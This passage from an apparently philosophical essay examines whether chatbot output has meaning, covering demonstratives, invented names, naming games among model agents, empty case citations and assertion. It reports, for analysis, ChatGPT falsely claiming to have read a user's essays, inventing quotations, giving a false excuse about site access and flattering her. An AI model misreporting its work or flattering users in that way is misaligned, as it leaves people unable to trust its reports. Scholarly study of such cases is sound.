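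The extension's implication for misunderstandings is harder to accept. Suppose a user misreads an ambiguous output and the chatbot goes along with the misreading for the rest of the conversation. If later discourse settles the meaning, the user's reading has become correct. Chatbots have a well-documented tendency to agree with their users, so the extension could make many misreadings correct. It therefore needs some limit on which later events can settle the meaning.

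### Allowing one use several meanings

Nowak and Michaelson, in *Meta-metasemantics, or The Quest for the One True Metasemantics*, question whether each use of a word like "that" must have only one semantic value, that is, one contribution to what is said. They start from the commonplaces that speakers usually know better than anyone else what they have said, but can also be wrong about it.

A speaker's intention and his pointing can conflict, as an example from the philosopher David Kaplan shows. A man keeps a picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap on the wall behind him, but somebody has replaced it, without his knowledge, with a picture of Spiro Agnew, an American vice president. Without looking round, the man points to the picture and says, "That is a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century." He said something true about the picture of Carnap if his intention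 determines what "that" refers to, but something false about the picture of Agnew if his pointing does.

Kaplan thought that the man had said something false, and Nowak and Michaelson find this natural. As a compromise, some philosophers propose that the word refers to what the speaker intends, but only if the speaker makes that intention clear enough. "That" would then probably refer to nothing in the man's case. Nowak and Michaelson object that this weakens the second commonplace, because people can say something different from what they think they said, not just fail to say anything.

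They propose instead that the word "that" has both semantic values, and that the one that matters depends on what we want to explain. If two listeners have bet on whether the man's statement is true, they need the value that comes from his pointing, and on that value the statement is false. If we want to know whether he was sincere, we need the value that comes from his intention. He has no beliefs about the picture of Agnew, so it would be wrong to accuse him of lying about it.

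Grindrod thinks this pluralism suits language models, because it lets speakers' intentions determine one kind of meaning without requiring them for every kind. When a chatbot uses the word "that", the word could lack the value that comes from an intention and still have a public value. This goes beyond the cases Nowak and Michaelson discuss, in which the speaker has an intention and the two values differ.

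Unlike ersatz meaning, the public value gives us a standard by which a particular reader can be wrong. A sceptic could reply that the two are the same, because on some accounts the public value is whatever a normal listener would take the speaker to be referring to, and for a chatbot this may involve pretending that there is a speaker with something in mind. But Nowak and Michaelson insist on such a standard, since they think a speaker and a hearer can both be mistaken about what a demonstrative referred to. By that standard, a reader who objects that baseball bats are not mammals has misread the answer about flying mammals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to deny this, which seems much less plausible.

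### Following "those pieces" through a conversation

In Amanda Guinzburg's conversation with ChatGPT about which essays to send to a literary agent, the output included the request "just send over those pieces". When she asked how ChatGPT would know which were strongest, the reply was that it would know by reading "them". Stone and Stojnić observe that "those pieces" and "them" both apparently refer to her writing.

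The accounts agree that the phrase refers to her essays. The conversation is about her essays, and they fit the word "pieces", so they are the obvious candidate for the most prominent referent. The later discourse supports the same answer, because she goes on to send links to her work. Any reasonable reader would also interpret the phrase this way. On the pluralist account, only the value that would come from an intention is missing, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye could treat the phrase as piggy-backing on her request.

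Suppose instead that a user mentions three finished essays and two unfinished poems before the chatbot asks for "those pieces". The phrase could refer to the essays or to all five works, and it isn't clear that any rule of prominence determines which. If the user sends the essays and the chatbot outputs "Thanks, that's everything I needed", a futurist can say that the phrase referred to the essays. If the user closes the window without replying, no later discourse settles what the phrase referred to, and a reasonable reader may be unable to tell.

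A human editor who had written the same request could say what she meant. Nowak and Michaelson describe a similar case in which someone playing a shell game points vaguely and says "that one". Two onlookers have bet on her choice, and they would naturally ask her which shell she chose. The chatbot will also answer if the user asks which pieces it meant, but if it had no intention when it wrote the request, the answer can't be a report of one. The answer can still settle which works the user should send, as a further contribution to the conversation.

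None of the accounts settles what an ambiguous or context-dependent word means when there is no conversation. Suppose a base model with an empty prompt outputs "She sent them yesterday" and then stops. No earlier text makes anyone prominent, and no reader could reasonably choose a woman or say what she sent. If a person had written the same line on a blank card, it could still be about their sister and some letters, at least if intentions can determine reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that the model's output has no definite content in this case.

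But this failure doesn't affect everything the model outputs. The word "sent" still has its English meaning, and we can still say what would make the sentence true for a given woman, set of things and day. If the same model had output "Madrid is the capital of Spain", no pronoun would have needed a referent.

Developers could try to avoid the problem by having chatbots repeat nouns instead of using pronouns. Stone and Stojnić consider this remedy for another of ChatGPT's replies to Guinzburg, in which it claimed that it had not mentioned certain references because it "never saw them". Replacing "them" with the full phrase makes the sentence longer and slightly more confusing, but just as misleading, because the preceding words already make clear what "them" refers to.

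### Pointing, intonation and shared surroundings

Grindrod concedes that theories which explain context-dependence without intentions often appeal to pointing, intonation or what the participants can perceive, and that language models have little access to these. This limits text-only models, but the limitation comes largely from writing itself. People who write letters can't point either, so they describe what they mean. A letter writer also has intentions, though, which may settle what the words leave open.

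Spoken output removes part of the limitation. Stone and Stojnić note that the sentence about Thatcher and Reagan becomes acceptable if the speaker puts contrastive stress on "her", which can then refer to Thatcher. The stress changes how the two clauses relate, so they are no longer parallel in the same way. A voice system that stresses the word has therefore produced a sentence with a different meaning. In some systems, a separate program reads aloud text the language model has already written. If intonation works by convention, as Stone and Stojnić think, that program could change what the sentence is about by adding stress, whatever state the language model was in when it chose the words.

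Images can also help. If a user sends a photograph of some bottles and asks which one contains olive oil, "the red one" may be enough to identify it. If the bottles look the same, the system may have to draw an arrow on the photograph to show which bottle "that one" refers to. Stojnić has argued that pointing gestures belong to the grammar of the sentences they accompany, and an arrow might be treated the same way. *Demonstratives, Gestures, and Logical Form* finds weaknesses in her arguments. But the arrow may not need to be part of the grammar. As in the case of Carnap and Agnew, there is a public sense in which "that one" refers to the bottle the arrow points to, whatever the system's inner states are.

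Shared perception is harder to supply. When a goat walks into a room, someone can say "That is no goat!" without pointing, because everyone present has noticed the same animal. A system with a live camera and a voice could say "that" just as the goat came in, and the timing would help show what the word referred to. A system that receives only an occasional photograph may miss the goat, or respond when the user is already looking at something else. A text-only chatbot would need the user to mention the goat first.

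## Trying the accounts on hard cases

People were using "Madrid" and "that bottle" long before any chatbot output them. The chain, naming-practice and function accounts all depend on such earlier use, so they agree about most ordinary examples. They agree about some, but not all, of the cases where that use is missing or different: when a model introduces a name itself, when several models come to share a label, when a name stands for nothing, and when the training text had no meaning or a different one.

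### Models as libraries

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has called language models a "cultural technology" that, like a library or a printing press, passes on what people have written. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop this idea, add the claim that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and call the resulting view bibliotechnism. They defend it in the first half of the paper and discuss a problem for it in the second.

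On this account, when a biographer writes "Shakespeare", that occurrence of the name has basic meaning, which by definition only a being with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce. The name on page 13 of a later printing has derived meaning because it is causally connected with what the biographer wrote. So does the name on a photocopy, even if the page flew into a faulty copier and nobody wanted a copy.

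Unlike a library, a model produces sentences that nobody has written before. To show how a new sentence could still have derived meaning, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name, chosen at random from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might output "Plato was born in 1564". Even if nobody has written that sentence before, it is meaningful and false. Its words come from earlier texts, and its structure comes from the sentence the program received. By contrast, if a program that strings single words together at random happened to output "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word would have derived meaning but the sentence would have none, because the words would be in that order only by chance.

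Something in a language model must therefore hold the words of a new sentence together. Grammar is not enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald propose a property they call intelligibility:

An occurrence of a string is intelligible in a language if and only if someone could understand an occurrence of that string according to the language's conventions.

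The proposal is that a model's sentences have derived meaning because the model is causally sensitive to the intelligibility of its training text. Intelligibility alone isn't enough, because a sentence that the wind makes in the sand is intelligible in this sense but has no meaning. A rough test for causal sensitivity is that a model trained on intelligible text should reliably produce intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish should produce gibberish. Language models pass on both counts. Lederman and Mahowald think that a bigram model's longer sentences probably lack meaning, but a bigram model differs from a language model in degree, which doesn't seem to justify such a sharp line.

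Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning, but say this is only because copying preserves the original text. If someone copied out Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* by hand and made bad enough mistakes, the copy would not preserve what Carson meant. The program that swaps names is a fairly good answer to their argument, since it changes what the sentence is about, yet the result still seems to be a false sentence about Plato.

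They also pose a dilemma about what "understand" means in the definition. If a reader understands a string just by interpreting it according to the conventions of some possible language, then every string is intelligible, because any string fits the conventions of countless possible languages. The output would then have only ersatz meaning. If understanding instead requires the reader and the producer to converge on one interpretation, then nobody can understand the output of a model without intentions. The first half is weaker than it looks, because the definition can specify English, the actual language of the training texts. The second half assumes that understanding a sentence always means finding out what somebody had in mind, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

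### Names that a model introduces

Lederman and Mahowald doubt that derived meaning can explain new names. They prompted ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts so the user could guess who it was. ChatGPT described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But if the model did invent the name, no training text used it for him, so it has no earlier reference to inherit.

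In their second example, a model makes a picture out of keyboard characters, names the figures in it, and describes the picture using those names. Even the named figures did not exist until the model produced them.

A bibliotechnist could look for human intentions somewhere other than in the training text. Lederman and Mahowald consider four places:

- The people who rate responses. But a model without this training could probably do the tasks well enough for its names to have an equal claim to refer.
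- The developers. But one team might build a model to measure the probability of sentences, and another might build the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second model's names referred.
- The user who writes the prompt. But a random process might happen to produce the same prompt, and they think the name would still refer.
- The reader. They consider this the most promising option, but find it too generous. If frogs evolved to croak a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain, listeners could learn about the weather from them, yet the frogs would not be speaking English.

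The reply about random prompts is the least convincing. On Lederman and Mahowald's own view, a sentence that a random process produces is meaningless, so a random prompt contains no request for a name. Someone who thinks the user's request helps to fix the reference can reasonably deny that the response to such a prompt names anybody.

If the model has intentions, we can easily explain its new names: it introduced "Marion Starlight" intending to refer to Robespierre, just as a person would. To argue that models may have intentions, Lederman and Mahowald turn to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. An explanation is good in this sense if it yields accurate predictions for a wide range of circumstances and those predictions are easy to work out. Explaining an apple's fall by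 its "desire" to reach the ground fails this test, because we have no independent way to tell when the apple will have that desire. Explaining a person's behaviour by their desire for coffee does much better, since it lets us predict that they will buy a cup and won't want another after drinking several.

Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history. If we assume the model believes this, we can easily predict that it will describe Lu as teaching students and reading French. Predicting the same output from the weights would take far too much work. Interpretationists can therefore hold that the model has the belief, without claiming that it is conscious or that any particular part of the network is the belief. They would withdraw the claim if the model's answers about Lu, and about everything else, were wildly inconsistent.

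Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that invented names provide some evidence that models have such attitudes. They also have some sympathy for the more modest response that most output has derived meaning but invented names have none.

Even this cautious conclusion depends on what else could explain the reference. For an interpretationist, the model's behaviour determines whether it has intentions. Giving consistent clues about one person is relevant behaviour, but the further claim that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre adds little to that evidence. Anyone who rejects interpretationism will ask whether a name could get its reference without an intention.

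### Whether the facts can fix a new name

Stone and Stojnić argue that it can. They hold that the reference of a new word depends on the circumstances in which it is introduced and on rules of discourse. "Bromance", for instance, referred from its first use to a real kind of friendship, whatever its inventor thought such friendships were like. For the guessing game, they imagine a human player who hopes to describe Paul Barras, another politician of the Revolution, but misremembers the history and gives roughly the description ChatGPT gave. They judge that the text is about Robespierre anyway.

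However, the description does not fit only Robespierre. Stone and Stojnić's version leaves out the Committee of Public Safety, but even with that clue, the description also fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon, who sat on the committee with him and were guillotined on the same day. Readers probably think of Robespierre first because he is the most famous. If so, the facts in the description are not enough to fix the reference.

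The verdict about the human player is also doubtful. The game requires the player to pick a person and then give true facts about that person. When the player finally reveals that the answer was Barras, the others would naturally complain, "But Barras wasn't executed!" They would be treating the clues as false statements about Barras. They may add that the player described Robespierre, but that doesn't mean the name referred to him. Similarly, Luke's one belief about Peano described Gödel, although his word "Peano" referred to Peano.

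The drawing gives Stone and Stojnić a better case. A friend draws a rooster and a frog and says, "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker", but meant to give the names the other way round. Ted is still the rooster. The sentence itself assigns the names by description, much as Kripke's speaker gave the name "Alfred" to whoever bought the first copy of a book. If a model outputs the same sentence under its own drawing, "rooster" has its usual English meaning and can pick out the rooster in that drawing. A defender of intentions can reply that the friend at least intended to name something. The example shows that an intention doesn't decide which figure gets which name, but it leaves open whether naming can happen with no intention at all.

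"Marion Starlight" may need a different explanation, based on where the clues came from. If they came mainly from texts about Robespierre, the name refers to him under the dominant-source rule, even though many of the clues also fit Saint-Just. Researchers could test this by stopping the model after a few clues and asking it many times who the person is. If the answers varied between Robespierre and Saint-Just, it would be doubtful that anything had settled the reference by then. Researchers could also alter the model's states connected with Robespierre and see whether the clues changed. We can't infer the results of such tests from a single successful game.

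A chain account explains how a name keeps its reference when it passes from one user to the next. Koch allows a model's design to replace the intention needed to pick up a name, but this doesn't explain how a model could start a chain. Evans's early theory holds that a name refers to the main source of the information associated with it, which favours Robespierre as the referent. His later theory requires a use to belong to a naming practice, and "Marion Starlight" has none until the user starts using the name too.

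The drawing also shows that Grindrod goes too far in describing models as "only ever consumers". A picture made of keyboard characters is text, so even a text-only model can deal with it directly. It can change the cockerel's tail and then add new information about Ted to the conversation. This is close to what Evans's producers do, although they usually deal with a person or a place.

On Millikan's theory, a new name has no lineage and so no function of its own. The theory can explain some new signals, such as a bee's dance for a patch of flowers that no bee has danced for before, because a general rule maps features of the dance onto locations. But no rule maps the letters of "Marion Starlight" onto Robespierre. The theory can more easily explain "Ted is the rooster", since people have long used sentences of that form to introduce names, and the form has survived because it works.

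### Labels that models agree on

A name usually needs more than one user, and researchers have studied how groups of models come to share one. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli 2024, later published in *Science Advances*) adapted the naming game, a standard model of how a group without a leader settles on a word. In the main experiments, a population consisted of 24 agents, all running the same language model. At each step, a program picked two agents at random, and each agent chose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. An agent's prompt listed both players' choices and the results from its last five interactions. The prompt didn't mention a wider population, and no points depended on agreement across the group.

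The population settled on a shared letter with all four models tested: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. With three of them, it did so by the fifteenth round. Agents also reached agreement in populations of up to 200 and with sets of up to 26 letters.

Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference. In a version with only Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third interaction they chose it about 56% of the time, because agents with different histories responded differently to the two letters. A group of agents that always output the other letter could also overturn an established choice if it made up enough of the population, from 2% to 67% depending on the model and the letter.

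Later experiments found broadly similar results. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that, for every model whose agents reached agreement, the agents did so faster than in the classical naming game, which takes a median of 2,076 interactions. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) notes that in some earlier work groups reached agreement only below a certain size, which varied with the model.

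The winning letter doesn't refer to anything. In the classical naming game, the agents are looking for a name for some object. The prompt that Flint Ashery and colleagues print mentions no object, and the player has to pick an "action" from a list of letters. Agreeing on M is therefore like agreeing to drive on the right. It is a convention, at least in the loose sense of an arbitrary pattern that a group shares.

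All four accounts seem to give this result. Nobody named anything M, so no chain leads back to a thing with that name, and Evans's producers have nothing to deal with. Agents keep using M because matching benefits both players, which gives it something like a stabilizing function, but it performs this function without mapping onto anything in the world. Adding intentions would not change the result. If 24 people played the same game for money, they would intend only to match each other, and their letter would refer to nothing.

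The game also requires very little of its players. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) replaced the language models in its simulations with tables, taken from four models, that gave the probability of each word for every possible memory.

In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave their agents computer-generated pictures of alien creatures, rocks and artefacts to name. Each agent combined a text-only language model with the image-matching model CLIP and a private memory that linked invented words to pictures. In each round, a speaker chose a picture and output a three-syllable word that was not in an English dictionary. A hearer received the same picture and output a word without seeing the speaker's. Both agents then received feedback on whether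 their words matched. With five agents and five pictures, the first match came in round 35, and there were no failures after round 165. With twenty agents and ten pictures, agreement reached 95% after about 4,570 rounds on average.

These words more plausibly refer to something than the letter M does, but it isn't obvious what. They can't refer to the alien creatures, which don't exist. They might stand for the pictures, or for a kind of appearance. Sendra-Arranz and colleagues say the words are grounded through their association with regions of CLIP's vector space, but this doesn't explain what makes those vectors represent one thing rather than another.

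Another limitation is that the hearer never has to use the speaker's word to find a picture. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) sets a more demanding target, a shared mapping between words and perception that works in both directions. Suppose one robot output an invented word, another went to the right rock, and the word stayed in use because such trips succeeded. The word would then work much like a bee's dance, and on the function account it would clearly refer. The chain and naming-practice accounts could agree that it refers, since the robots would have introduced it while dealing with the rock itself.

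### Names with nothing behind them

Chatbots also produce expressions that seem to refer to real things but don't. Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT whether it was really reading her essays, since it hadn't mentioned Madonna or Instagram. Stone and Stojnić report that ChatGPT's answer praised "the bit about Instagram as 'a collective adolescent breakdown'". She replied that she hadn't written that line.

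This phrase is a description, and English determines that it would fit only a passage in her essay that calls Instagram a collective adolescent breakdown. The essay has no such passage, but we still know what she would have had to write. The linguistic accounts can easily explain this, because each word in the phrase has its own history of use.

Stone and Stojnić mention that invented references disrupted high-profile legal cases in 2023. Suppose a chatbot outputs that the court in "Harlow v. Penrose Shipping" allowed a late claim, but there is no such case. The surnames and the legal "v." have long histories, but no chain of use connects the whole name with a judgment. There is no naming practice either, because nobody has dealt with the case and passed on information about it. The function account better explains what has gone wrong. Lawyers keep using names of this form because they lead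 readers to judgments, and this one can't perform that function.

People use empty names too. Nineteenth-century astronomers looked for a planet inside Mercury's orbit and called it "Vulcan", but there is no such planet. Philosophers disagree about whether "Vulcan is small" is false or neither true nor false. A linguistic account of chatbots doesn't have to settle this, because it can treat "Harlow" the same way as "Vulcan", whichever view is right.

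Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to say that the invented case name "Harlow v. Penrose Shipping" is meaningless, but they say the same of every genuine case name that a chatbot outputs. They can distinguish the two by saying that a reader who pretends a lawyer wrote the text will find a judgment only for the genuine name. That is enough for checking citations, but it places the fault in the reader's pretence instead of in the citation.

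The accounts differ more if there is a real case called "Harlow v. Penrose Shipping" but it appears nowhere in the chatbot's training text or the conversation. A lawyer who looked up the name would find a judgment, but on a chain account the chatbot's words didn't refer to it, because the match is a coincidence.

Suppose instead that no case has this name, but the chatbot took nearly all the details from one real case with a different name. The dominant-source rule then seems to imply that "Harlow v. Penrose Shipping" refers to that case, and that the citation is a true statement with the wrong label. Few judges would accept that defense. But the same rule implied that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre, so a defender of the rule needs to explain why the two names differ. Perhaps they differ because the guessing game calls for a new name, whereas a citation is supposed to use the name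 a case already has. The source of the details could then determine what a name refers to only when everyone can treat the name as new.

If the lawyer asks for the full judgment and the chatbot produces several pages, "Harlow" may come to stand for those pages, as "Ted" stands for a figure in a drawing. A judge could then truly say "Harlow is a fabrication", but it would still be false that a court had decided Harlow.

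### A corpus that never had any meaning

An invented case name appears among words with ordinary meanings, but in Grindrod's artificial language no expression stands for anything. A model could still learn to predict that language well.

All four accounts imply that the output would mean nothing. There would be no chains connecting words to things, no naming practices, no stabilizing functions and no speaker's intentions. The output would also fail Lederman and Mahowald's condition, because the language has no conventions by which anyone could understand it. The output could mean something only if relations among words are enough for meaning.

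Such a corpus is harder to construct than it may seem. If someone replaced every English word in a library with an invented one, the result would be English in code, even though it would look like an uninterpreted language. Its words would still have histories that lead back to cities and people. On a chain account, a model trained on it should count as producing meaningful text, even if nobody can read that text without the key. To avoid this, the corpus has to come from rules that have nothing to do with what anybody wanted to say.

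In English, "umbrella" often appears near "rain" because people use umbrellas when it rains, whereas words in the artificial language would appear together only because of its rules. Grindrod's example therefore shows that skill at prediction is not enough to give output meaning or to connect a model with the world. It leaves open the possibility, which Coelho Mollo and Millière defend, that a model can gain such a connection by predicting text whose patterns do depend on the world.

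### The same strings with other meanings

English* raises the opposite difficulty. Everything in its corpus has a meaning, but not the one it has in English. A model trained on it would be identical to one trained on English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the example against Lederman and Mahowald. If intelligibility varies while the output stays the same, the model is sensitive only to patterns that usually accompany intelligibility.

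But this example varies the meaning of the strings while keeping them intelligible. People who speak English* can understand the training text and could understand the model's output. An English speaker could also understand the strings in line with the conventions of English, which is all the definition requires for intelligibility in English. Lederman and Mahowald's own test compares intelligible text with gibberish, and a model trained on gibberish would not produce the same output.

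The example does refute a stronger claim, that a model's inner workings always reflect what the words in its training text mean. Even so, they can reflect many differences in meaning, and they fail to reflect only those that don't affect the text. Suppose that English* differed from English only in that "Madrid" named Lisbon and "Lisbon" named Madrid. Its speakers would write "Lisbon is the capital of Spain", and a model trained on their texts would learn to do the same. To keep the corpus unchanged, we would also have to change the meanings of "Spain", "inland" and many other words, or suppose that the speakers were usually wrong or lived in a different world.

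An externalist can accept all this, since two identical models with different histories are like the speakers on Earth and Twin Earth. Izzy, who learned everything from a screen, might have ended up in the same inner state if the screen had shown him English* with the same patterns of text, but his words would presumably have had English* meanings. A photocopier would also produce identical sheets from an English page and a matching English* page. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies keep the meaning of the original, so a machine can preserve meaning without being able to detect a difference in meaning.

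A variation causes the externalist more trouble. Suppose a company trains a model on English texts, and someone copies its weights onto a computer in the English* community. People there find the model as useful as one trained on their own texts. If the history of the words determines their meaning, the output is English, and its readers have misunderstood every sentence. That may be acceptable on the first day, but it is hard to believe after they have relied on the model successfully for ten years.

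The externalist could answer that the model's words gradually acquire a second history after training, because users' prompts contain English* words and the model's responses depend on those prompts. On this answer, the output's meaning changes while the weights stay the same, much as "Madagascar" came to name an island without anyone deciding that it should. But the externalist then has no precise account of when the meaning changes.

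A dagger (†) in the table marks a verdict that an account seems to imply but that its defenders have not stated for that case. The other verdicts come from Lederman and Mahowald, Stone and Stojnić, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye.

| Case | Chain of use | Naming practice | Function of words | Speaker's intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Marion Starlight" | No reference to inherit; Robespierre, if the facts can fix a new name | Robespierre by main source; nobody if a practice must already exist † | The name has no function yet † | Robespierre, if the model has intentions |
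| "Ted" for a figure in a drawing | No reference to inherit; the cockerel, if the facts can fix a new name | The cockerel, with the model as a kind of producer † | The cockerel, through a form used for introducing names † | The figure the model intends, if it has intentions |
| The letter M in a naming game | Refers to nothing † | Refers to nothing † | Has a function but refers to nothing † | Refers to nothing, even with human players † |
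| Invented words for pictures | Possibly the pictures † | Possibly the pictures † | Unclear until hearers use the words to find things † | No meaning if the agents lack intentions † |
| An invented court case | Refers to nothing † | Refers to nothing, or to a real case that supplied the details † | Refers to nothing and fails to perform its function † | Meaningless, like a genuine citation from a chatbot † |
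| A corpus that never had any meaning | No meaning † | No meaning † | No meaning † | No meaning † |
| English and English*, with identical models | Different meanings † | Different meanings † | Different meanings † | No meaning in either case |

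## Deciding what follows about the system

Suppose that one of the linguistic accounts is right, and "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is a true English sentence when Claude outputs it. We would still need separate arguments to show that Claude told the user a fact, that Claude knows the fact, and that Claude has a mind.

### What was wrong with ChatGPT's replies

Stone and Stojnić go through Amanda Guinzburg's June 2025 conversation with ChatGPT, which she published as screenshots, in detail. Guinzburg asked how ChatGPT would know which of her essays were strongest, and the reply was that it would read them as an editor or agent would. She sent a link to the first essay, and the next reply described it as "a stunning piece", although the system had not retrieved the text. Later, ChatGPT's output included repeated claims that it was reading her work, and quoted lines she had never written.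 When she pointed this out, ChatGPT produced an apology and an explanation that it could usually read articles on the website Medium but couldn't access another site, Substack. This explanation was also false, because the system hadn't read the Medium articles either.

People call these replies false, fabricated and flattering, and Stone and Stojnić argue that all three criticisms assume the replies mean something. The argument is strongest for "false", since only something with content can be false. It also works for the fabricated quotations, because the complaint is that they describe a passage that doesn't exist. It works less well for flattery. Stone and Stojnić say we can't tell whether a text panders to a user's beliefs until we know what it means, but a mirror that makes people look slimmer flatters them without saying anything.

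Praise can be flattery even when it is true. Stone and Stojnić imagine a future system that can judge essays and does find Guinzburg's stunning, and they think gushing praise from it would still be manipulative. They make a similar criticism of ChatGPT's unrequested offer to write part of her letter to the agent. An offer is neither true nor false, but this one seemed designed to keep her using the product.

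If output can be false about essays, it can also be true about other things. The journalist Ezra Klein asked GPT-5 to find a camp for two days when the usual ones were closed. It produced almost a dozen names, all of which referred to real camps, and Klein enrolled his children in one of them. But the fact that one answer is meaningful and true doesn't show that the next will be true.

### Whether any observation could decide against ersatz meaning

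Hattiangadi and Schoubye can explain both conversations by ersatz meaning, which readers give the output by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. In their version of the ant example, the trail is shaped like "A bat is stuck in the window". Sita finds the trail and automatically takes it to be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, whichever comes to mind. If someone presses her, she readily agrees that it means nothing. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) had already explained our interactions with chatbots as a kind of make-believe.

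In the exchange about flying mammals, readers take "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and informative. Hattiangadi and Schoubye propose a general rule that, other things being equal, readers should choose the interpretation they can expect to benefit their knowledge most. Cappelen and Dever use a similar rule to argue that the output of AI systems really has meaning, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye use theirs only to decide which pretence is most useful.

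They would say that ChatGPT's claim to be reading the essays was "false, on [its] most natural interpretation", as they say of invented facts in general. So the two sides agree on which outputs to correct. They can also agree on every fact about the network and its training, and both expect Guinzburg to feel deceived and Klein to find a camp.

They may differ about what people will say when pressed. Sita immediately gives up the idea that the ant's trail has meaning. We don't know whether Guinzburg would agree that the reply hadn't really been false if we explained to her how language models work. If researchers asked many users and most still called it false, that would be evidence that they hadn't been pretending, but not that the output has meaning, because they could all be mistaken. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would then have to say that readers are mistaken, rather than pretending as they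 now claim.

The rule about knowledge also causes Hattiangadi and Schoubye some trouble. Suppose a friend of Guinzburg's already knows that ChatGPT opened nothing. In its ordinary sense, "I am actually reading them" is false, and the friend learns nothing from it. If "reading" meant "receiving links to", the sentence would be true, and the rule seems to favour that interpretation, or at least to allow it. But nobody would accept that the reply meant this. They can answer that the pretence comes first, and that a competent speaker wouldn't use "reading" in that way. The output then has the same meaning under the pretence as it would under the conventions of English.

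No observation seems to fully decide between the two views, so we have to compare them as explanations. The linguistic account is simpler here because it explains the ordinary meaning without a pretence. That won't persuade anyone who has an independent argument that meaning requires intentions, but someone checking a chatbot's answers doesn't need to wait until the dispute is settled.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye acknowledge, but leave open, the question of how we learn from a model's output if it is meaningless and therefore isn't testimony. Mallory's comparison between chatbots and scientific instruments suggests one answer, since we learn the temperature from a thermometer without anybody telling us. Those who think the output is meaningful face the question too, because testimony is normally an assertion, and a sentence can have a meaning without anyone asserting it.

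### Meaning something and asserting it

Green uses the example of actors to separate saying something from committing oneself to it. Only the second is what J. L. Austin called an illocutionary act, such as an assertion or a promise. An actor who cries "The ship is sinking!" on stage uses an English sentence and understands it, but isn't telling the audience that a ship is sinking. Green takes no position on whether language models perform illocutionary acts, and warns against inferring that their words are meaningless if they don't.

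Whether a chatbot can assert anything depends partly on what an assertion is. Cappelen and Dever sort the main theories into four groups, which define assertion by the norms that govern it, its effects, its causes, or the commitments that come with it. A chatbot could easily meet a condition about effects, because people come to believe what they read. A requirement that assertions be caused by beliefs would be much harder to meet.

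In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) propose two requirements for being an asserter. An asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. The second requirement comes from their view that assertion is a social practice with norms. They think that a base model fails the first requirement, and that a model fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first but fails the second.

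The requirement of sanctions is plausible for people. Someone who is caught making things up loses something when her colleagues stop believing her. Users who stop believing a chatbot seem to treat it like a faulty thermometer. Developers do retrain models after bad outputs, and a defender of chatbot assertion could count this as a sanction, but the developer is usually not the person the model misled, and we adjust faulty thermometers too. If a sanction has to matter to whoever receives it, we can't decide whether chatbots assert things without deciding whether anything matters to them, which is the kind of question the linguistic accounts of meaning avoided.

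Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find strong reasons both for and against the thesis that some current chatbot output counts as assertion. They end up calling chatbots "proto-assertors", a category at the edge of assertion proper.

### Speaking on somebody else's behalf

If a chatbot asserts nothing, perhaps somebody else asserts things through it. When a father sends his daughter with a message, he makes the assertion and she is only his proxy. Nickel, and later Green with Jan Michel, defended a similar view about machines. The view suits a railway sign that displays train status, because the people who set up the sign decided what it would report.

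Williams and Bayne raise two problems for extending the view to chatbots. The first is that a proxy needs a principal, the person it speaks for. Guinzburg was told that her essays were being read, but it is unclear who was telling her, since nobody at OpenAI had decided to. The principal is clearer in a case that Green and Michel discuss, in which a police department deploys the system.

The second problem is that there are two kinds of proxy, conduits and spokespeople. The daughter may be just a conduit, but a spokesperson can also make assertions about what the principal believes, and can be blamed for getting them wrong. Williams and Bayne think that treating chatbots as conduits underplays how much they seem to contribute. Treating them as spokespeople doesn't avoid the difficulty about assertion, because a spokesperson has to meet the ordinary requirements for making assertions.

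The view holds when a user asks a chatbot to draft an email and then sends it under her own name, because she has asserted its contents. Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions in this way. But the case doesn't show that the draft had a meaning before she adopted it, since Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that she gave it one by adopting it.

Courts have had to decide who is responsible for a chatbot's output. The chatbot on a German cosmetic surgery clinic's website described the clinic's two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held. Eckert reports in *Liability for AI* (2026) that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop making this claim on 12 May 2026, in a judgment that was not yet final. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the court rejected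 the defence that the chatbot was a third party, a ruling consistent with a Canadian decision from 2024.

Holding the clinic liable does not imply any particular theory of assertion. A shop is responsible for a misleading sign even if a printer's error put the wrong words on it and nobody at the shop meant them. Likewise, the clinic can be liable whether it made an assertion through the chatbot, the chatbot made one, or nobody did.

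### Whether the answer depends on the framework

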